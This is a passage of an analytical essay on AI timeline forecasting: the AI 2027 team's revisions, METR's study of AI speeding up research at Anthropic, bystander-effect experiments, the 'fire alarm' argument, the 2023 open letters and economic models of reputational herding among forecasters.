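| April 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

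Other forecasters also lengthened their timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. In early 2026 many well-known forecasters shortened their timelines again. They may have been responding to the same evidence, or to one another.

Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Changes in both directions are therefore a healthy sign, but their size also matters. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo asked how volatile the team's estimates were as each new data point came in. A standard test is to add up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's probability for an event. If the forecaster starts at *p* and always responds correctly to evidence, the total should average no more than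 *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a starting probability of 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and down to 20% again has already reached 0.27, and has probably been overreacting. The medians in the table cannot be used for this test because they refer to different milestones, but the team also publishes full probability curves, which could be used for a fixed event.

### The authors mark their own work

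These are some of the results behind the 65% figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February 2026:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The headline figure depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this method worse and led with the lower result. To turn the pace into a date, they divided the scenario's timeline by 0.65. The start of 2027, when the scenario has the takeover of programming, was 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the takeover to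 late 2027. Superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Because they expected the growth of computing power to slow, they moved the first date to mid-2028 and the second to mid-2030.

By August, AI 2027's forecasters thought the true pace was between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Revenue had grown faster than in the scenario. But AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI would speed up research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and how much the public would care about AI. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened.

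*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), posted by an outside reader that autumn, had been more generous, concluding that events were about one month behind the scenario. This suggests that the AI 2027 team did not grade itself leniently, although it chose which predictions to count and judged for itself that most of the unquantified ones were on pace. Kokotajlo has also said that he held some predictions back, so the public record is incomplete.

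A more serious limit is that a good score for 2025 is weak evidence for the claims that made AI 2027 alarming. Someone could have predicted OpenAI's revenue and the state of AI agents just as well while believing that no intelligence explosion would ever come. Testing whether the forecasters' probabilities are sound would also take many forecasts and outcomes, and AI 2027 is only one scenario. It is better evidence about the forecasters' conduct. They published figures that could embarrass them and lengthened their timelines when they found their model was wrong. People who only wanted to alarm the public would have had little reason to do either.

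### METR inside Anthropic

The last and largest revision followed an investigation by METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

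METR relied publicly on an index that combines many test scores into one measure of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

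Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

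Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the removed evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
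2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of labour times compute.
3. With experiment compute on its old trend, researchers must therefore work between 2² and 3² times as fast, or four to nine times.
4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup needed today is higher still, maybe ten times.

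In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one, which roughly matches METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. This speedup came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario and surprised the team. Less than three months before, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been under 4%.

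A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After seeing the report, someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should put the probability that the speedup was real at only 25%. That probability rises to 67% for someone who already distrusted the model and started at 20%. The team had good reason to distrust the model, having rebuilt it once and revised its inputs twice within a year.

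They checked the new date in several ways. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is limited evidence for the date because most of these methods rely on the same company's index, its employees' impressions or its own chart of how much work it has automated.

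### November 2026

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position two weeks later. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic would naturally have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that METR had ruled out only training compute as the explanation. Under Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour speedup needed.

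Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports, because a researcher who really worked seven times as fast with AI should prefer losing 98% of colleagues to losing the AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared OpenAI's best AI with GPT-5.2, an older but still useful model, so the answer understates the gain over having no AI. Tadepalli's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that METR's report has no evidence on whether automating AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in everything else. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research but deny that this would follow.

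Others thought the revisions were overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that both companies profit from being believed, so an unpaid outside check is more credible than their own statements. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

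Outside this circle, many people dismissed the forecast without looking at the numbers. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes how the audience laughed when he asked about the existential-risk activists at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. Wennerberg accepts that the forecasters are sincere but finds their manner unconvincing, since most people who expected a substantial chance of extinction within a year would be frantic, and the forecasters publish careful charts. Forecasters have trouble being believed whichever approach they take, because protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates look sincere but unbalanced, and researchers who hedge and calculate look as if they do not mean it. The audience may have laughed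 because the subject embarrassed them or because they honestly believed the claim was absurd, but nobody at the talk recorded their reasons.

Even interested listeners lost some of the forecast's precision. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and might come in 2028 or 2029. Patel's written introduction says that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20% and his median date for full automation at 2040. Yet Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected, including the need for a plan. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about something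 he considered only slightly more likely than not, but many people will remember it as a failed prophecy.

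## Experiments on why people in groups do not react to danger

When an audience laughs at a warning about AI, an observer cannot tell whether people find it absurd or merely embarrassing. In a laboratory, psychologists can show everyone the same sign of danger and change only who else is in the room. The best-known experiment of this kind used smoke as the sign of danger, and people who worry about AI often cite it to explain why others do not worry.

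### The smoke-filled room

In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled out a questionnaire in a waiting room, white smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. It kept coming until it obscured their view. If nobody had reported it after six minutes, the experimenters stopped. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, compared three situations:

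| People in the room | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 10% reported it |
| Three students | 8 groups | Someone reported it in 3 groups |

The actors glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. Nine of the ten students tested with them also stayed, coughing and waving the fumes away from their faces.

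If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of the groups. Someone reported it in 38% of them, which is what we would expect if each student had only about a 15% chance of doing so. The samples were small, and a result of one student in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 98% and 38%.

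Students who had stayed in the room told the experimenters that they had not thought there was a fire. They thought the smoke was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or artificial smog. Two, in different groups, suggested it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, but they did not seem bothered by this. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

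### Three reasons for sitting still

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three causes that Latané and Darley identified, under the names social influence, diffusion of responsibility and audience inhibition. In plainer terms:

- In pluralistic ignorance, people misread one another. Everyone is uneasy but tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.
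- When responsibility is diffused, people may be quite sure there is an emergency but assume that somebody else will deal with it.
- People who fear embarrassment suspect a real danger but would rather risk it than look foolish.

Each cause has a different remedy. Telling people what the others really think would correct pluralistic ignorance, but it would not help a group in which everyone is waiting for someone else to act. Making one person responsible for acting would help that group. Anonymity helps only people who fear embarrassment.

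Darley and Latané studied diffusion of responsibility in a separate experiment. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, then heard a recording that sounded like one of them having a seizure. The listeners could not see one another, so they could not be misled by others' calm faces. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

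In the smoke experiment, the students' explanations fit pluralistic ignorance best, because the students had convinced themselves that there was no fire. But people who are afraid of looking foolish may also convince themselves that there is no danger, and sincerely report that belief.

It is often sensible to be reassured when other people are calm. Suppose a student sitting with two others sees smoke and thinks there is a 20% chance that it means fire. He expects each of the others to stay calm 25% of the time if there is a fire and 90% of the time if there is not. If both stay calm after judging the smoke for themselves, he should lower his estimate to about 2%. If they are calm only because he looks calm, their calm is almost no evidence and he should stay near 20%. Pluralistic ignorance is the mistake of treating copied calm as independent evidence. Researchers can make the same mistake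 about their own field, because many of their untroubled colleagues may have copied their opinions from a few others.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near. His argument runs as follows:

1. People in groups hesitate to react to ambiguous danger because they do not want to look panicky. They mistake this feeling for uncertainty about the danger itself.
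2. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is a less reliable sign of fire than visible smoke. Yet people leave when they hear one. An alarm must therefore work by making it socially safe to react, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too.
3. No event will do the same for AGI. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can say that the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they will be right, as they were about chess.
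4. Leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with existing tools, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when AI impresses them in conversation. By then AGI will have arrived or be very close.
5. Anyone who waits for an alarm will therefore wait too long, and should decide what to do while the evidence is still disputed.

Yudkowsky also cited inventors who had misjudged how close they were to succeeding, though those cases are weaker than he thought. His better evidence came from a conference where a panel of eminent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of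 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached about 90% on that test in 2019, so the Winograd forecast seems to have been correct. Even so, the silence suggests that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not rest on a detailed model of progress.

He suggested that readers test their own hesitation by imagining that AGI has an even chance of arriving by some year, and that everyone on Earth agrees both about this and about what to do. If acting now feels much easier in that case, he said, the hesitation was never really about the date. But the test cannot distinguish fear of embarrassment from two good reasons why acting would feel easier. Universal agreement would itself be strong evidence, and some precautions, such as a pause in AI development, work only if others join in.

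The third step has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a page from an AI safety FAQ, notes that AI has met the benchmarks people once proposed as signs of AGI, and that few people concluded from this that AGI was imminent. It adds that some saw ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it drew public attention to AI and more people then began to work on safety. In November 2026, well-informed forecasters still differed by more than a decade about when AI would fully automate its own research.

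### Bystanders often do help

Yudkowsky expected the smoke result to survive psychology's replication crisis, in which many famous findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. The general effect has survived, but it is much smaller than the smoke experiment would suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others makes a person less likely to help. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was weaker when the emergency was dangerous.

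An earlier experiment by Peter Fischer, described by the British Psychological Society, found that the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with another apparent participant did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that people recognise an obvious emergency without needing to see how others react.

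The danger from AI is disputed and hard to picture, so it belongs with the ambiguous cases, where the presence of other people most discourages a reaction. But if this effect weakens as a danger becomes plainer, clearer evidence should gradually make people more likely to react, even if no single event ever settles the argument.

Bystanders behave differently in real emergencies. For *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%. Many of the conflicts took place near bars, where drink may have made people bolder, but the footage had no sound, so it missed anyone who intervened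 only by speaking.

The study did not measure whether each person helps less in company, though many people treated it as a refutation of the bystander effect. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened, so most bystanders did nothing. The result is compatible with the bystander effect because a large group is likely to include someone who acts, even if each person is unlikely to. If each person has a 15% chance of acting, as in the smoke groups, and they decide independently, someone will act in about 39% of groups of three but in 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%, of groups of 16.

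Thousands of people work on AI, so somebody will give a warning even if most of them are very reluctant to speak. People have been giving warnings since the 1960s. However, one worried researcher cannot change how the world develops AI, whereas one or two bystanders can break up a street fight. If silence is a problem here, it is because the precautions need many people to act at once.

### Grace's reply

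Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposed. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, but the person sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting those who have not seen the fire. They also give people an excuse to leave other than fear, such as a rule, an official or an unbearable noise.

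She describes a more gradual way that groups come to act. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern then builds or fades depending on what they find. The first person to leave takes the greatest social risk and makes leaving easier for the next. On this account, people who worry about AI do not need a single decisive event before they act, because each new piece of evidence and each respected colleague who speaks up makes acting a little less socially risky. It is also less embarrassing to point to an impressive new AI system than to admit to private dread.

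Grace accepts that embarrassment probably makes society too slow to react, but she argues that the experiments don't establish this. There was no fire, so the groups who stayed in their seats were right, unlike the people who rushed out alone. The experiment therefore cannot show that groups generally underreact. Three people who all doubt that the smoke is dangerous may also have better grounds for staying than one person with the same doubt. Latané and Darley could reply that the students did not know the smoke was harmless, so staying was too risky even though it turned out to be safe. That is a fair answer for a smoke-filled room, where checking takes little effort, but it is less persuasive when the precaution is halting a major industry.

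She is also unsure whether the embarrassment has much to do with fear. She thinks she would find it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a room full of people filling out questionnaires if she saw hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. If people simply dislike standing out, the pressure on their forecasts depends on what the people around them believe. A university researcher might hide the belief that AGI will arrive in three years, while an employee of a leading AI company might hide the belief that it will take fifty.

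Grace also notes that many people eagerly advertise their fears. She suggests that once enough people share a worry, they form a side whose members approve of one another's alarm and do not mind mockery from outsiders. People who warn about AI have had their own organisations, forums and conferences for years, so someone who joins them now is in a very different position from a student alone with two strangers who show no reaction.

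Her most practical suggestion is that people can build alarms by writing rules long before an emergency. Someone who writes a rule that early does not look frightened, and those who follow it later are only doing as they were told. AI companies have since written thresholds of this kind into their safety policies. Applying them still takes judgement, since METR and Anthropic could still disagree in 2026 about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one.

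### From six minutes to several years

The students in the smoke experiment had six minutes to react, did not know one another well and barely spoke. People who disagree about AI have had decades to publish arguments, run surveys and question each other's reasons. All that discussion might have cleared up misunderstandings that would persist through a few minutes of polite silence.

People can misjudge each other's views for years when the subject is sensitive enough. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women's right to work outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs. This experiment is closer to a public debate than the smoke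 experiment is, because the false belief had lasted for years and correcting it changed what people did. Critics of silence about AI would need to measure a similar gap between what people think and what they suppose others think.

The students in the smoke experiment also had less to lose by acting. They could report the smoke by walking down a corridor, whereas a government that acts on a warning about AI may give up economic growth or fall behind a rival, and a researcher who speaks out may risk their career. People may therefore do nothing even when they understand one another.

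### One person's threshold

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting in public what one believes or wants because of social pressure. It differs from pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistake about what other people think, but the two reinforce each other. When many people hide their views, others get a false picture of what is normal, and more of them hide their own views.

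Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Many people had publicly supported governments they disliked. Once some protested without being punished, others followed, and governments that had looked secure fell within months. Afterwards, people had a reason to claim falsely that they had always been opponents.

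The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how little it can take to start or stop such a cascade. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

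If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still starts rioting, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but a reporter who saw 100 rioters in one square and one in the other would naturally assume that the crowds had very different opinions.

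If speaking out about AI works like this, we can infer little about how many people are worried from how many speak out. Many people could be afraid during a long silence, and a small change in one person's courage could set off a sudden wave of warnings. But people may have thresholds for reasons other than fear of ridicule. Someone who waits until 30 experts have signed a letter may think that 30 experts are better evidence than one, which is a sound reason to wait.

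### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter soon had more than 1,000 signatures, and eventually more than 30,000. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

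The Center for AI Safety tried to solve the problem seen in the smoke experiment. It said that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that its statement on AI risk was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. A list of names does this well because each signatory can see the others' names and knows that the others can see theirs. Organisers can also collect signatures privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to go first.

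Surveys give some support to the idea that the letters revealed worries people already had. Grace reported in 2021 that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in autumn 2023, after the letters, the median private estimate was still about 5%, although public statements had changed far more.

But GPT-4 came out about a week before the first letter, and researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A 5% chance of disaster in 2060 is easier to ignore than the same chance in 2047. Hinton said he had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. Leaving Google made it easier for him to talk, but he was at least partly reporting a new belief rather than revealing an old one. The threshold model can describe how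 the signatures spread without explaining why the first people signed.

Commercial motives are harder to rule out for the company leaders. The one-sentence statement did not require them to do anything, and it implied that their products were powerful. None of the three had signed the letter calling for a pause. But most signatories did not run AI companies, so a wish to advertise cannot explain why everyone signed.

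### Asking people to predict each other

LEAP and other surveys could test for pluralistic ignorance by comparing respondents' own forecasts with their guesses about one another's. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which should narrow any gap between the two, so a large gap would be more striking.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used this method on a related question. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would first have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. As with AGI, confidently predicting an early date can sound eccentric. In 2022 a Google engineer drew wide attention and some ridicule by claiming that a language model already had subjective experience.

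The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI had subjective experience at the time, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's answers were similar, at 5%, 30% and 60%. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, both groups gave a median of 2050.

Respondents also predicted when each of the two groups would expect conscious AI. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the real medians, although each was accurate about its own members when the question asked for years. The guesses may have been early because people who expect conscious AI soon talk about it more. The smoke experiment would suggest the opposite error, with people overestimating how sceptical others are.

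This is the most direct evidence here on whether AI researchers misjudge one another, and it counts against the idea that most of them privately have short timelines. It is not decisive, because the question was about consciousness, and researchers could feel differently about admitting that they believe AGI is imminent. Only about 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. However, the invitation described the topic only as AI, so people had little chance to stay away because they found the subject silly.

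Guessing games cannot detect people who misreport their own views even in a survey, but a list experiment can help estimate how many there are. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as that AI is likely to surpass humans within five years. If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, yet nobody has revealed a personal answer. If only 25% of similar people agree when asked directly under their own names, the difference of 15 percentage points measures how many conceal their agreement. If more people agreed in public than in private, that would suggest they feel pressure to sound alarmed.

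## Models of how reputation changes what forecasters say

Employers, clients and journalists judge forecasters by what they publish, which gives forecasters reasons to publish something other than what they believe. Economists have modelled what people would do if they cared mainly about that judgement. The wish to look competent can push a forecast towards the consensus or away from it, depending on how the audience assigns credit and blame.

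### Wrong together and wrong alone

In the best-known model, from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers making investments may copy one another and ignore good information of their own because they worry about their reputations. Economists call this reputational herding. Each manager may be acting rationally, even though society loses the information they ignore.

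In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, but doesn't know which. Each privately sees a signal of whether the investment will pay, but only an able manager's signal is informative. Employers later compare both decisions with the result to judge who is able.

The model assumes that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains, "Smart agents observe a piece of the same truth". An unforeseeable event will mislead all the able managers at once, so a manager who made the same mistake as the others may still be able, but one who was wrong alone probably isn't.

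Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that able managers all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and that everyone else's signal is a coin toss. The investment starts with an even chance of paying. If employers assume that both managers followed their own signals, they should put these probabilities on the second manager being able:

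| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

If the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, the two signals cancel out and the investment again has an even chance of success. Copying then gives the second manager an average reputation of about 56%, compared with 33% for dissenting. Employers who realize that the second manager would copy whatever the signal learn nothing from agreement and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for the manager than 33%.

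Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the model that herding does not always need shared mistakes. Without them, the second manager in the example would be indifferent between copying and dissenting, but only because the investment's chance of success started at exactly 50%. Had it started at 60%, the conflicting signals would have left it at 60%, and the manager would have looked abler on average by backing the likelier outcome, whatever his or her private signal. They also describe statistical herding, in which people copy others simply because others' choices are good evidence. An AI researcher who defers to colleagues for that reason may be reasoning soundly.

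### Why a contest rewards exaggeration

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to seem well informed with forecasters who compete for a single prize. If published forecasts of an AI milestone centre on 2050, one forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight, then that forecaster's honest forecast is 2040.

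A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may have a reason to name a date later than their best guess. Suppose the consensus is 2050, the forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and averaging the two gives a best guess of 2040. If the forecaster says 2040, an audience that expects honesty will infer that the private evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster thinks 2040 is the best guess, and would look better informed if the audience believed the private evidence had pointed there. To create that impression, the forecaster has to say 2045, halfway between 2050 and 2040. A sensible audience will come to expect this shading and stop taking the numbers at face value. In the end, forecasters can credibly reveal whether their evidence points earlier or later than the consensus, but not by how much.

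Suppose instead that whoever comes closest to the truth gets all the attention. A forecast of 2040 still has the best chance of being right, but a winner near the consensus has to share the attention with many rivals. A forecast slightly closer to 2030 is almost as likely to be right and has fewer rivals nearby. When there are very many forecasters, the formula in Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, gives the private evidence a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5, which moves the forecast to about 2038.

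Exaggeration hides less information than shading, because anyone who knows the rules of the contest can work backwards from a forecast of 2038 to the forecaster's private evidence. Marinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that judging forecasters only against one another may produce more informative forecasts. But readers of AI forecasts seldom know what each forecaster is competing for.

Both results assume that the audience eventually finds out what happened. Marinovic and colleagues say that if it never did, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus. They also describe models in which forecasters know how good their own evidence is. An extreme forecast then suggests strong evidence, so forecasters exaggerate to look confident. For an event decades away, concern for reputation could therefore push forecasts either toward the consensus or toward extremes.

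### When it pays to warn

A simple illustrative calculation shows how rewards and penalties can silence one person and not another. Suppose a forecaster neither gains nor loses by staying with the consensus, loses *L* for a lone false alarm and gains *G* for a lone correct warning. A forecaster who thinks the danger has probability *p* should expect to gain *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* from a warning, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*).

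Someone with *L* = 4 and *G* = 1 will warn only if the danger seems more than 80% likely. With *L* = 1 and *G* = 4, the threshold is 20%. If both people believe the chance is 50%, the first expects to lose 1.5 by warning and stays quiet, while the second expects to gain 1.5 and warns. Listeners would naturally think that the two disagree about the danger, although they agree.

If the first person stays silent, we can infer only that they put the danger at no more than 80%. If the second person gives a warning, we can infer only that they put it above 20%. A warning from the first person would be much stronger evidence than one from the second. Neither threshold is related to when society should want to hear a warning. Most people would want to know about a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, but neither person would mention it.

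In this example, a forecaster who stays silent loses nothing, because everyone who missed the danger shares the blame. If the audience also punished a failure to warn, with a penalty of *M*, the threshold would fall to *L*/(*L* + *G* + *M*). With *M* = 3, the cautious person's threshold would drop from 80% to 50%.

A forecaster could avoid the choice by publishing the probability itself. That works only if the audience remembers the number, which Kokotajlo's interviewer failed to do.

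### Economists and stock analysts

Researchers have tested these ideas on economists and stock analysts, whose forecasts can usually be checked within a year or so. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after forecasts far from the consensus, even at the same level of accuracy. Other studies have found that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew of these risks.

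In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) examined the forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that Business Week published at the end of each year. His sample ran from 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 computer models, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. If they cared only about accuracy, experience should not have had that effect. "What they get paid for is their reputation," Lamont told the magazine.

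*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted Lamont's result with data from a second survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and attributed the conflict to a difference in method between the two surveys. One important difference is that the bank does not publish forecasters' names. If this caused the conflict, the two results together support Lamont's explanation, because older economists were bolder only where they could win public credit.

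In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum collected 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators over twenty years. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent consultants, who need to attract clients, to care most about publicity. On average, the corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points, the banks' by 0.41 and the independents' by 0.82.

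Forecasters would have been more accurate if they had stayed close to the consensus. Of the 38 organisations with the longest records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and the consensus had a typical error 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. But an unusual forecast that comes true can establish a forecaster's career. The newsletter honours each year's winner at a dinner, and when Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the top forecast. Journalists rarely name the worst forecaster, because publications want people to keep taking part. In the earlier calculation, *G* is large for an independent consultant and *L* is close to zero.

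Laster and colleagues also showed that publicity can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. If forecasters all believe the same probabilities and each cares only about being the one who gets it right, their forecasts will be spread over the possible outcomes in proportion to those probabilities. If 100 such forecasters agreed that there was a 10% chance of AGI arriving in 2028, ten would name 2028 and the rest would name other years.

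The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Publicity therefore seems to have made forecasts more extreme without making them consistently more optimistic or pessimistic.

Marinovic and colleagues used the Business Week forecasts for 1972 to 2004 to estimate how much weight economists gave their private information. An honest forecaster should have given it a weight of 0.13, but the estimated weight was 0.27. This is evidence that economists exaggerate rather than herd, at least when they publish under their own names. But overconfidence in their own judgement would produce the same result. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, likewise found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their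 own news, which they explain by psychology rather than reputation.

### What this suggests about AI forecasters

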